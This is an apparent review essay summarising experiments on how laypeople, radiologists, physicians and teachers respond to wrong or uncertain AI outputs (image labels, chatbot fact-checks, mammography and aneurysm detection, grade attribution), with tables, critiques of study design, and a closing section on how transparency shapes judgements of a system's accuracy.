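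In an April 2025 survey, reported in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) varied whether a post's claim was true separately from whether its image was AI-generated. They showed participants 24 posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with a photograph or an AI image. One true post used an AI image to report that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of the series *Wednesday*. One false post used a photograph to report an unknown species in Chernobyl. Participants said whether they believed each claim.

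One group saw no labels, and a second saw a label on every AI image. In the third group, two of the six posts of each kind were mislabeled, so four photographs had an "AI-generated" label and four AI images had none. Earlier research by Wittenberg and colleagues had found that labels reduce belief in misleading AI images, but it tested only posts with such images, so it couldn't show whether labels helped people tell true claims from false ones.

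Labels might have made people think harder about every claim, or at least about the labelled ones. Either way, their judgements should have become more accurate. The results fit a simpler explanation, which is that people took the label as a sign that the claim was false:

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| **AI image, usually labelled** | People believed it less, and were wrong more often | People believed it less, and were right more often |
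| **Photograph, usually unlabelled** | No detectable change | People believed it more, and were wrong more often |

*Changes are relative to the group that saw no labels.*

The effects were small. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of the false claims with AI images when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But the labels made people less accurate on other claims, so people with labels were slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones (d′ of 0.41, compared with 0.47 without labels; p = 0.046). The labels changed a few judgements, about as often for the worse as for the better, and these figures don't suggest that people simply followed them.

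Participants could have avoided this error without knowing anything about the news, because they had read that the labels marked images AI might have generated and that their task was to find false claims. But they had trouble judging the claims themselves. Their d′ of 0.47 is low, so they were close to guessing on many posts, and a label that seemed relevant gave them something to go on.

On a real platform, the label might be a useful clue to whether a post is true. In the survey, half of the AI images accompanied true claims, so the label carried no information about truth. Höltervennhoff and colleagues took their material from fact-checking sites, where they found too few true claims with AI images, so they had to write true captions for images that had come with false ones. Fact-checkers pick out doubtful stories, so their sites don't show how common true posts with AI images are. But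 if false claims come with AI images more often than true claims do, people who are suspicious of labelled posts will be right more often than they were in the survey.

People were also bad at noticing the planted errors. Afterwards, 72% of the group with wrong labels said they had seen unlabelled AI images, compared with 67% of the group whose labels were all correct. For photographs falsely labelled "AI-generated", it was 53% compared with 49%. Most participants suspected the labelling system of making mistakes whether or not it did. This is hard to call blind trust, but the labels still influenced their judgements.

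It isn't clear why the labels had this effect. The researchers can't rule out that some participants thought AI had written the caption too. In an experiment on headlines by Altay and Gilardi, people similarly assumed that AI had produced an entire article. The greater belief in false claims with photographs resembles the "implied truth effect", which may also have contributed to the results for suspected deepfakes. However, Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for unlabelled headlines.

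### Headlines that a chatbot called false or left uncertain

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether 40 political headlines were true and showed its answers to participants. The errors were the model's own, but the researchers knew which answers were wrong and showed everybody the same ones.

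| ChatGPT's answer | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| "False" | 4 | 18 |

One group saw no fact-checks, a second saw ChatGPT's answer below every headline, and a third could click to see the answer. Half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it. Some participants probably remembered the news, but the rest could only judge whether a headline sounded plausible.

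Seeing ChatGPT's answers made people no better at telling true headlines from false ones, even though it had identified 90% of the false ones. This was partly because its answers made people judge some headlines less accurately. Belief in the four true headlines it called false dropped by 12.8 percentage points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. Its correct "false" verdicts on the other 18 false headlines did not significantly change belief in them.

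The drop for true headlines is the more reliable result. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 6.9 to 18.7 points, and it is based on four headlines. The rise for uncertain headlines has an interval from 1.7 to 16.4 points and is based on only two headlines, so a peculiarity of one of them could have caused it.

ChatGPT gave uncertain answers about 15 headlines, 13 of which were true. Readers' belief in those 13 did not rise significantly. It should have risen if readers who saw ChatGPT call one headline after another false had reasonably concluded that the rest were more likely to be true.

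Human fact-checks worked much better, widening the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mostly because people believed more of the true ones. This doesn't establish that people trust human fact-checkers more than AI, because the human fact-checks plainly stated whether each headline was true and commented on the publisher's reputation, while ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines. DeVerna and colleagues also added the human fact-check group a year later, and told its members only that they would see fact-checking information.

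When people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdict on a headline, many read a correct "false" verdict and kept their opinion. Those who chose to see it were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't. The verdict probably didn't cause this, since people may have looked up headlines they already believed.

ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and its error rates are a poor guide to current chatbots. People's responses to wrong or hesitant answers may have changed less. The film experiments, with data from 2026, show that confident wrong answers can have a far larger effect when people have no opinion of their own.

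### Which of the two errors had more influence

None of these studies directly tested whether false positives or false negatives mislead people more, but three offer some evidence. In the survey of posts, a false positive is a photograph with an "AI-generated" label, and a false negative is an AI image without one. Removing the label from some of the AI images made people believe the claims beside them more often. Adding a label to the same number of photographs had no detectable effect, although the result was in the expected direction.

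This suggests that false negatives did more to change people's judgements, but the published analyses give conflicting results on whether the difference is more than chance. If the two errors had equal and opposite effects, they would cancel out over the 24 posts. The model of individual answers indicates that they didn't (p = 0.001), but the analysis of each participant's general readiness to believe claims found no significant change (p > 0.07). Each participant in the third group also saw only four errors of each kind.

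Participants' opinions lean the same way. When asked which mistake was worse, 34% chose leaving an AI image unlabelled, 17% chose putting an AI label on a real photograph, and 48% thought them equally bad. In discussion groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues held before the survey, a few people argued that a wrongly labelled photograph is easier to expose because other pictures of the same event usually exist. Others hadn't realised that a real photograph could receive the label. One group worried that wrong labels on historical photographs might lead people to doubt events such as the Holocaust.

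The headline experiment measured only one of the two errors. If the fact-checker is looking for false headlines, calling a true one false is a false positive, and people clearly responded to it. A false negative would be a false headline that ChatGPT called true, and there were none. An "unsure" answer does not count as a false negative because it makes no claim that a reader could wrongly adopt. Even if it did count, the falls and rises in belief were too similar in size, given their margins of error, to show which error matters more.

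The study of faces contained 20 errors of each kind, but Pearson and colleagues don't report how often people followed each. They report that participants leaned towards answering "real", which would suggest that people followed false negatives more readily, but the statistic behind this claim seems to measure a general willingness to accept guidance. As the paper defines it, the statistic depends on how often people agreed with right and with wrong guidance, regardless of which answer the guidance gave, so it can't show whether they preferred "real" to "synthetic". The overall follow rates, 76% for right guidance and 43% for wrong, produce a value of −0.26, very close to the published −0.28.

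In the drone experiments, participants were more willing to change their answer from enemy to ally when the robot disagreed than from ally to enemy. The odds of switching were about 1.6 times as high. If the task is to detect enemies, the robot's negative answers were therefore more persuasive than its positive ones. Holbrook and colleagues think this was because people were reluctant to kill, even in a simulation. In the tissue task, if there was any difference, participants were more willing to accept a "positive" diagnosis. Both results would make sense if people prefer whichever answer seems less likely to lead to a terrible mistake, since a false alarm in the drone task means firing a missile at a civilian, while one in the tissue task means more tests for a patient.

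## Tests with radiologists, doctors and teachers

Most participants in the experiments so far were laypeople without the professional knowledge to check the AI's answer. Radiologists have that knowledge, and hospitals expect them to catch the software's mistakes. Researchers test whether they do by running reader studies, in which several professionals (the "readers") judge the same set of medical images. The researchers know the right answers, usually from biopsies, other scans or later check-ups, and either plant wrong suggestions or pick images on which a real system has failed. In the strongest design, each reader judges every image with and without the software, several weeks apart, and the judgments made without it serve as a baseline.

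### Wrong categories on mammograms

Radiologists categorise mammograms (breast X-rays) on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (very probably cancer). In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to categorise 50 mammograms with the help of a simulated AI. The AI's first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

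| Radiologists | Right category when the AI was right | Right category when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 80% | 20% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81% | 25% |
| **Very experienced** | 82% | 46% |

On average, the inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for two or three of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, and the very experienced ones did so for five or six. The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to Inside Precision Medicine.

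The wrong suggestions probably didn't cause the whole 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study didn't measure their unaided accuracy. Right suggestions helped them reach 80% accuracy, and they would have made some of the mistakes behind the 20% without any suggestion. The 20% also doesn't mean they followed 80% of the wrong suggestions, because a radiologist who rejects a wrong BI-RADS category can still choose another wrong one.

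A suggested category can be too high, which resembles a false positive, or too low, which resembles a false negative. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the other groups to follow suggestions that were too high. Their average bias score was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced radiologists. The study's abstract doesn't compare the two kinds of error, so these scores don't show which kind radiologists were more likely to follow.

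In another experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, subtler errors misled radiologists less often. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone and later with AI. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. Human-AI Coevolution's *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports automation bias in 36.1% of these cases when the AI gave no explanation, with the least experienced radiologists the most susceptible.

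### Aneurysms that were not there

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, studied only false positives. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst and bleed. The researchers chose 20 brain scans that a radiology practice's commercial AI had already processed. On ten of them, the AI had marked a harmless structure, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm. All its marks on the other ten were correct. Nine readers judged the 20 scans with and without the AI's marks, at least four weeks apart. They rated each artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm) and said whether the patient needed another scan.

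The table covers the ten false findings, which the three readers in each group judged 30 times in total.

| Readers | Rated "certainly no aneurysm" without AI | The same with AI | Follow-up recommended without AI | The same with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 63% | 23% | 10 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| **Moderately experienced** | 60% | 47% | 11 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| **Very experienced** | 63% | 63% | 11 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

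The change from 63% to 23% shows that inexperienced readers became less sure, but many may still have rejected the finding. Kim and colleagues count a rating of 2, which means an aneurysm is unlikely, as a negative diagnosis. By that standard, the inexperienced readers' specificity across all the scans fell from 81% to 66%, which could be due to chance. The follow-up recommendations are stronger evidence of harm, because another scan affects the patient even if the reader thinks an aneurysm is unlikely.

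The same readers also gained the most from the AI. They found 69% of the aneurysms without the AI and all of them with it. Together, the three readers made 11 more correct detections with the AI, but also 12 more follow-up recommendations for harmless structures. This ratio would look worse in a clinic, where aneurysms are much rarer than in the experiment (about 2% of people have one).

Some follow-up recommendations may not have reflected belief in the AI's finding. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a positive AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Many of the readers also assumed that the manufacturer had designed the AI to miss as little as possible, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook. They were willing to rely on the AI when it marked nothing, but the experiment could not test this confidence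 because it included no aneurysms that the AI missed.

### Cancers that the software missed

Relying on software to mark cancers led readers to miss some that it did not mark in a study of computer-aided detection (CAD), a forerunner of current AI tools. CAD marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British readers the mammograms of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. The readers recommended further tests for only 52% of the women with cancer. This surprised the researchers, so they asked 19 other readers to judge the same mammograms without the software.

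| Mammograms | Right decisions with CAD | Right decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancer, correctly marked (10)** | 81% | 90% |
| **Cancer, only other areas marked (11)** | 53% | 66% |
| **Cancer, nothing marked (9)** | 21% | 46% |
| **No cancer, areas marked (12)** | 92% | 87% |
| **No cancer, nothing marked (18)** | 94% | 88% |

Readers with CAD caught less than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. Some of these cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. When Alberdi and colleagues left out the six that experienced readers considered undetectable, the shares rose to 33% with CAD and 54% without it.

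The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, so differences between the groups may account for part of the gap. Readers with CAD recommended further tests less often in every row of the table, including for cancers that the software had marked correctly. Their 9-point disadvantage on those cancers can't come from incorrect marking. If it reflects a general reluctance to call women back, the missing marks could account for about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers.

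The readers had good reason to find an unmarked mammogram reassuring. All 20 had used the software in an earlier trial, in which each set of 60 cases had only one or two cancers with no marks, compared with nine in the new set. Nobody told them that the software would now do worse, and four of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterwards thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five of the ten found its marks more useful than in the trial because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

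Alberdi and colleagues suggest that missing marks could mislead a reader in two ways. The reader may search the image less thoroughly, or may see an abnormality and decide it is harmless because the software hasn't marked it. In the second case, the reader uses the software to judge whether an abnormality is harmless, although its makers designed it only to draw attention to suspicious areas.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from England's breast screening programme as they judged 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with a current commercial AI. The AI had missed cancer in 14 of the cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Their eyes also settled on fewer points, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. That 6% drop seems too small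 to explain why readers lost almost half of their correct detections. They may have looked at most of the same places and interpreted them differently, although an average for the whole image can't show whether they looked at the tumour.

On the 14 healthy women with a false alarm, the readers made fewer mistakes when they saw the AI's wrong prompts. Their median specificity rose from 21% without the prompts to 39% with them.

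An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests a reason. The AI marked three areas on a normal mammogram but gave them suspicion scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on this mammogram without the AI, but only two did with it. The study counted any mark with a score of 10 or more as a positive, but a reader who was already worried could take a score of 35 as reassurance. The readers may also have judged the images differently the second time, because they always read them without the AI first.

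### Which error did more harm

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) showed six radiologists 90 chest X-rays, half from patients with lung cancer, and asked whether each patient needed a CT scan, a more detailed kind of X-ray. The radiologists worked without AI in the first session. In three later sessions, a simulated AI labelled each X-ray "Normal" or "Abnormal", and the experimenter also read the label aloud. The labels were the same in all three sessions, with eight false positives, four false negatives and 78 correct labels. The researchers left out one radiologist who hadn't fully believed the cover story.

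In one of the three AI sessions, the radiologists were told that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. In another, they were told that it would not. In the third, the result would stay in the file, and the AI also drew a box around each area it classified as abnormal.

| Session | Needless scans on the eight false positives | Missed cancers on the four false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 51% | 3% |
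| **AI result kept** | 86% | 33% |
| **AI result deleted** | 81% | 27% |
| **AI result kept, with boxes** | 81% | 21% |

This table can support either answer, depending on the calculation. In the session where the AI's result stayed in the file, radiologists agreed with 86% of the false positives and 33% of the false negatives, which makes false positives look far more persuasive. Compared with the unaided session, the error rate rose by nearly the same amount, 35 percentage points for false positives and 30 for false negatives. In relative terms, false positives multiplied the errors by less than two and false negatives by about twelve.

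These figures conflict because the X-rays were not equally difficult. The false positives were for healthy patients whose X-rays looked suspicious to about half of the radiologists without AI, while the four cancers were easy to see. Even so, a wrong "Normal" label led radiologists to miss the cancer in nearly a third of cases. A fair comparison would have needed cancers and healthy lungs that radiologists misjudged equally often without AI. It would also have needed more of both, since four cancers and five radiologists give only 20 judgements per session.

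The next table compares this study with the two that used mammograms. It gives the share of wrong decisions without and with the software.

| Study | What the software shows | Healthy patient, false positive | Cancer, false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alberdi and colleagues** | Marks on suspicious areas | 13% → 8% | 54% → 79% |
| **Taib and colleagues** | Marks with suspicion scores | 79% → 61% | 29% → 61% |
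| **Bernstein and colleagues, result kept** | "Normal" or "Abnormal" | 51% → 86% | 3% → 33% |

*For Alberdi and colleagues, false negatives are cancers with no marks at all.*

False negatives led to more errors in all three studies, but false positives did so only when the software classified the whole image. This fits Meyer's distinction between complying with a warning and relying on the absence of one. People who use software that marks many healthy breasts learn that a mark is weak evidence and that an unmarked image is probably normal. The readers in the chest X-ray study had no such experience with the simulated AI and had read only that it was fairly accurate.

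The pattern has exceptions. *The message matters* cites several earlier experiments in which wrong marks on mammograms led to more false alarms. Kim and colleagues' AI also marked areas, and its false positives influenced inexperienced readers, so the results in the table may depend partly on how experienced the readers were.

The eye-tracking study recommends that manufacturers focus on reducing false negatives, because readers may dismiss false positives. That is reasonable advice for software like the kind it tested, but lowering the threshold to catch more cancers would also add marks. AuntMinnie reports that readers took 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds when there were none. More false marks could also make readers less willing to believe the correct ones.

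Bernstein and colleagues found that radiologists agreed with false positives more often when the AI's result stayed in the patient's file (86% against 81%, p = 0.03). They suggest that radiologists see it as legally safer to agree with an AI result that is on record. The difference for false negatives was just as large (33% against 27%) but not significant (p = 0.13). There were half as many false-negative cases, so these results don't show that keeping the record affects only false positives.

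### Physicians who could see the outcomes

The radiologists in these studies received no feedback, so they had little chance to discover that the software was unreliable. The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) did receive feedback. They decided whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, and after each decision they learned whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive.

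The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. Physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The researchers considered 50 the right answer in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

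| | "Highly sensitive" patients treated | "Barely sensitive" patients treated | Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | Rating for "barely sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Useful drug (105 physicians)** | 89% | 56% | 70 | 51 |
| **Useless drug (118 physicians)** | 78% | 37% | 68 | 47 |

In the first experiment, the "barely sensitive" label led physicians to withhold a drug that worked. The average physician treated about ten fewer patients with this label than patients labelled "highly sensitive", which would mean about five fewer recoveries. In the second, physicians gave an ineffective drug to most of the "highly sensitive" patients and believed that it had helped them. Laypeople had made the same mistakes in an earlier version of the task.

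Physicians' failure to notice that the labels were wrong is easier to excuse in the first experiment. The average physician saw the drug's effect on about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With samples that small, the two recovery rates would differ by 20 percentage points or more about one time in six, even if the drug worked equally well for both groups. A physician who assumed that the hospital had validated the AI could reasonably want more evidence before rejecting its classification.

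That excuse is weaker for the useless drug. Physicians left an average of 19 "barely sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of them recovered. That should have made the physicians doubt that the drug worked, yet they rated its effectiveness for these patients at 47. The AI's label can't account for all of this error, because it only marked these patients as poor responders. Psychologists have long known that people overrate a treatment when most patients recover without it.

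Vinas and colleagues also asked the physicians in the first experiment how reliable they had found the AI. After 60 patients whose recoveries did not depend on the AI's labels, the physicians rated it 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither this rating nor their attitudes towards AI predicted how closely they followed the labels.

### Teachers and harsh grades

None of these studies shows whether professionals follow a wrong judgement more readily because it comes from an AI, but an experiment with more than 1,300 Greek teachers, described in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, tested this. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade, either too harsh or too lenient. Half read that another teacher had given the grade, and half read that an AI had.

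Teachers corrected harsh grades less often when they believed an AI had given them, but they corrected lenient grades about equally often whether or not they believed this. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, thinks people see strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. If marking means looking for faults, a harsh grade resembles a false positive and a lenient one a false negative. On this comparison, attributing grades to an AI made false positives more persuasive and had no noticeable effect on false negatives. The comparison is loose because a grade also depends on how much the grader thinks a fault matters.

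Monash Business School reports that the AI label widened the "grading fairness gap" by 22%, but doesn't say how many teachers corrected each grade. Without those rates, readers can't tell whether the difference was large or small, and many teachers may have corrected the harsh grade in both groups. The result also differs from the face experiment by Pearson and colleagues, in which people followed wrong guidance about equally often whether it came from an AI or from human experts.

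### What experience protects against

The studies by Dratsch and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues both suggest that experienced radiologists are harder to mislead, but Kim's aneurysm study is better evidence. In Dratsch's study, the very experienced radiologists may have been better at judging the 12 mammograms, with or without a wrong suggestion. In Kim's study, all three groups were about equally likely to dismiss the false findings when they worked alone, and only the inexperienced readers clearly changed their ratings when the AI marked those findings.

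Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-rays, and some also interpret them. Each participant looked for injuries or disease in three examinations of the hand or arm, first alone and then with feedback from an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. The mistakes were the AI's own, not planted. Wrong feedback lowered the students' accuracy from 59.0% to 49.4% and the qualified radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. These drops amount to about five decisions for the students and two for the qualified radiographers, so the difference between the groups could easily be chance. Students also reported changing their minds more often after seeing the AI's diagnosis (33% against 19%), which is firmer evidence that they gave it more weight.

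Experience seems to help less when the software misses something. The ten readers in the eye-tracking study had a median of 14 years' experience, but the AI's false negatives still lowered their sensitivity by 32 points. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) found the largest loss among the most skilled readers when they reanalysed the earlier trial of CAD, in which 50 readers had judged 180 cases with and without the software. On average, the software had made no significant difference. But it lowered the six most skilled readers' sensitivity by 14.5 percentage points on the 15 difficult cancers, while raising the other 44 readers' sensitivity by 1.6 points on the 45 easier ones, most of which it had marked.

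The software can only mislead readers into missing cancers they would have found alone, and skilled readers find more of the difficult ones. The estimate of 14.5 percentage points is uncertain because it represents only about 13 of 90 judgements, and the plausible values range from 3 to 26 points. Povyakalo and colleagues also chose how to divide the readers and the cancers into groups after they had seen the data. They ranked readers by their performance without the software, so the top six may have had a lucky session and would have done somewhat worse the next time anyway. The researchers think this is unlikely to have affected their results much.

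The whole pattern may arise because experts can check a false positive more easily than a false negative. When the software marks a spot, an experienced neuroradiologist can recognise, for example, a harmless loop in a blood vessel. If the software misses a tumour, the expert has to search the entire image and resist the impression that there is nothing to find. This explanation remains a guess, because the weak AI that Rainey and colleagues used made both errors and their results for wrong feedback combine the two. The chest X-ray study also shows that false positives can mislead qualified radiologists when the image is ambiguous.

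Being well educated or confident with technology is not the same as being skilled at the task. The Greek teachers who were young, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The physicians in the drug experiments had no experience with the invented disease, so their medical knowledge could not help them tell whether a label was right. Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors with research training might do better, because they are used to testing whether a treatment works.

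### Few readers and frequent errors

The aneurysm study included only three inexperienced readers, and the chest X-ray study analysed five radiologists from one hospital group. Kim and colleagues justified their sample size by counting 360 readings, but 40 readings by one person provide less information about radiologists in general than one reading each by 40 people. If one of the three inexperienced readers was unusually trusting, that person could account for much of the group's change.

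Simulated tools are less of a concern than the lack of real consequences, because false negatives also caused errors with real software in the studies by Alberdi and colleagues and by Taib and colleagues. Bernstein and colleagues point out that their radiologists knew no patient would be harmed and that nobody could sue them. The radiologists were probably also less tired than on a clinical shift, since many took part on days without patients. Being rested might have made them check the AI more carefully than usual, but having no real patient at stake might have had the opposite effect. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of clinical AI, Sánchez (2026) accordingly treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses and not as proof of harm.

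The error rates in these studies differ from practice more than any other feature does. The AI was wrong on 13% of the chest X-rays, 24% of Dratsch and colleagues' mammograms and 47% of the cases in the eye-tracking study, where two-thirds of the women had cancer. In a Swedish screening trial that Sánchez describes, doctors found about six cancers for every 1,000 women screened with AI, and between one and two more were found before the next screening. If about eight women in 1,000 have cancer and an AI misses a tenth of those cancers, it will miss a cancer about once in every 1,250 mammograms. Radiologists who see so few errors may be more trusting than the readers in these studies when the AI flags nothing, and each would have to read many mammograms before that trust led to a missed cancer.

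## How transparency changes what people think a system can do

People who rarely see a system's mistakes have to judge its ability from other things, such as its maker's claims or how much they can see of how it works. Advocates of transparency expect it to make this judgement more accurate. Most of the evidence comes from ratings and interviews.

### A mood meter that moved at random

In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) tested how people judge a system when they can't see how it works. They asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. As each person typed, the screen showed a moving gauge called the E-meter, captioned as an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative the writing was.

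The gauge actually moved at random after every word of more than four letters, with a slight drift towards positive or negative. Skipping short words such as "the" made it look more intelligent. Participants rated its accuracy from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate), and the median was 5, or "slightly accurate".

Participants explained away the meter's errors in several ways. One thought they hadn't given it enough text. Another admitted it had got one event out of three wrong, but still called it "rather accurate". Three seemed to believe it could detect real feelings that their words didn't show. One of these three thought the reading was too negative for the text, but attributed this to having written mostly about minor problems in a hard week.

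Some people tested the meter. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the meter rise both times and thought it had understood, but later decided it was wrong. A random meter moves in the expected direction about half the time, so a few such tests can easily seem to succeed.

Springer and colleagues acknowledge that 12 people are too few to show how common these reactions are. Four of the 12 were acquaintances, and the researchers revised the system after each of them used it. The other eight were volunteers from Reddit. Nobody used a working meter for comparison, so people might give any device of this kind a 5. The random drift would also have matched the general mood of the writing about half the time, and anyone who saw a match had some reason to call the meter accurate.

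*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on lie detection, provides better evidence that people expect too much of weak systems. Participants who had no information about an AI adviser's accuracy overestimated the weak and middling advisers but judged the best one roughly correctly.

### Highlighting the words behind the score

The next version of the E-meter actually analysed the text. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, trained a simple model on 6,249 short diary entries by 164 people who had rated their own moods. The model gave each of 600 words a fixed positive or negative weight and added up the weights in a text, ignoring context. Its average error was 15.83 points on the meter's 100-point scale, or about one step on a seven-step mood scale.

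One version of the meter showed only the gauge. The other also coloured each word that the model recognised, from green for positive to red for negative. The same model produced the score in both versions.

In the first study, 12 students thought aloud as they wrote. Half saw the coloured words while typing, and half only after they had finished. One student who had seen only the meter's gauge called it inaccurate and untrustworthy. When the colours appeared, the student worked out that the meter had counted "my best friend" as positive in a passage about the friend's arrest, and became more forgiving.

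The colours had the opposite effect on a student who had assumed that the score was a ratio of positive to negative words. This theory was wrong, because one strongly negative word can outweigh several mildly positive ones. When the colours didn't fit the theory, the student took this as a reason to doubt the system.

The second study measured these effects in 41 people, 23 with only the gauge and 18 with coloured words. Each person wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience. They then used seven-point scales to rate how positive their writing was, how positive the meter had judged it to be, and how accurate the meter was. Springer and Whittaker used the first two ratings to calculate expectation violation:

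Expectation violation = the gap between a person's rating of their own writing and the rating they thought the meter gave it

Someone who considered their text "strongly negative" (1) and thought the meter had called it "slightly negative" (3) would have a gap of 2. Among people who saw only the gauge, those with larger gaps tended to rate the meter as less accurate (a correlation of −0.90). Among people who saw coloured words, the correlation was −0.18, too small to distinguish from zero.

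The published regression allows a comparison of the ratings it predicts for each version:

| Expectation violation | Accuracy rating, gauge only | Accuracy rating, gauge and coloured words |
|---|---|---|
| **0 (perfect match)** | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| **1** | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| **2** | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| **3** | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The colours lowered ratings among people whose result matched their expectations and raised them among people whose result was far from what they expected. The two effects cancel out when the result differs from the expectation by about 1.3 points.

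When the result was unexpected, people who saw only the gauge had to guess what had gone wrong, and some decided it was measuring their typing speed. People who also saw coloured words could tell that the gauge was at least using the text, and several credited it with getting most words right.

When the result was as expected, people had nothing to criticise in the gauge alone, but the colours revealed small mistakes. For example, the model coloured "thrilled" green in "I was not thrilled". Springer and Whittaker's shorter paper on the same experiment, *What Are You Hiding?* (2018), quotes a person who objected to the word "family" being green because family was a bad subject for them.

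Some of these apparent mistakes were actually correct. The model treated "I" as slightly negative, which puzzled several students in the first study, but psychologists have found that people in a low mood use the word more.

Springer and Whittaker also draw on theories of conversation, in which people normally explain themselves only when something has gone wrong. An unneeded explanation may therefore make people suspect a problem. That could have contributed, but participants mostly commented on particular words, so the visible errors are the simpler reason.

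The study is small. The researchers could assign people to a version of the meter but not to a level of expectation violation, so people with large gaps may have differed in other ways, such as writing about more complicated events. The colours may also have changed how people rated their own writing. The evidence that the colours affected the two kinds of user differently is moderate (p = 0.022).

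### Whether the coloured words distorted people's judgement

The colours changed how accurate people thought the meter was, even though both groups used the same model with the same average error. A person who got a perfect match would have rated the model 7.0 in one group and 5.6 in the other, and these can't both be correct estimates of its ability.

The people who saw more were not necessarily further from the truth. Those who saw only the gauge judged the meter by a single reading, and their predicted ratings ran from 1.8 to 7.0. Neither extreme is a fair rating for a model that is typically off by one step. The coloured words narrowed the range to 3.5–5.6, which may be fairer.

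However, Springer and Whittaker asked how accurate people "found" the meter, and some may have taken this to mean the reading they had just received. If so, the people who saw only the gauge judged that reading well, and the colours distracted the others from whether it was right.

The coloured words did improve people's understanding of how the meter worked. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) describes a further experiment in which 74 people used both versions. About a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge said it took the context of their writing into account, which it did not. Hiding the workings had led them to credit the system with an ability it lacked. Someone who believes this has no reason to be careful with a phrase such as "not thrilled".

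Before using either version of the system, the 74 participants watched animations of both and expected the transparent one, with coloured words, to be slightly more accurate (4.57 against 4.24). After using both, they rated the two about equally for accuracy and trust, and they split evenly on which they preferred.

*What Are You Hiding?* proposes that a system should explain itself only when it detects that a user's expectations have been violated. This would probably keep ratings high, because it would reassure users who had noticed a problem and show nothing to those who hadn't. But it would do so even if the system was bad, and users who were wrongly satisfied would never see the evidence against it. Springer and Whittaker recognise part of this problem and suggest, for example, that medical systems should encourage doctors to question predictions.

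### A glimpse of the training data

A system can also be transparent about how it learned. Many classifiers learn from examples people labelled by hand. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a sample of labelled examples for "Emotion Reader AI", a system that supposedly recognised facial expressions. No AI was involved. One group saw happy and sad faces with correct labels, while the other saw them with half the labels wrong.

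People who saw the right labels rated the training data about three points more credible on a seven-point scale, and people who found the data more credible trusted the system more. Chen and Sundar estimate that this added credibility raised trust in the system's competence by 0.66 points, emotional trust by 1.46 and willingness to act on its output by 1.97.

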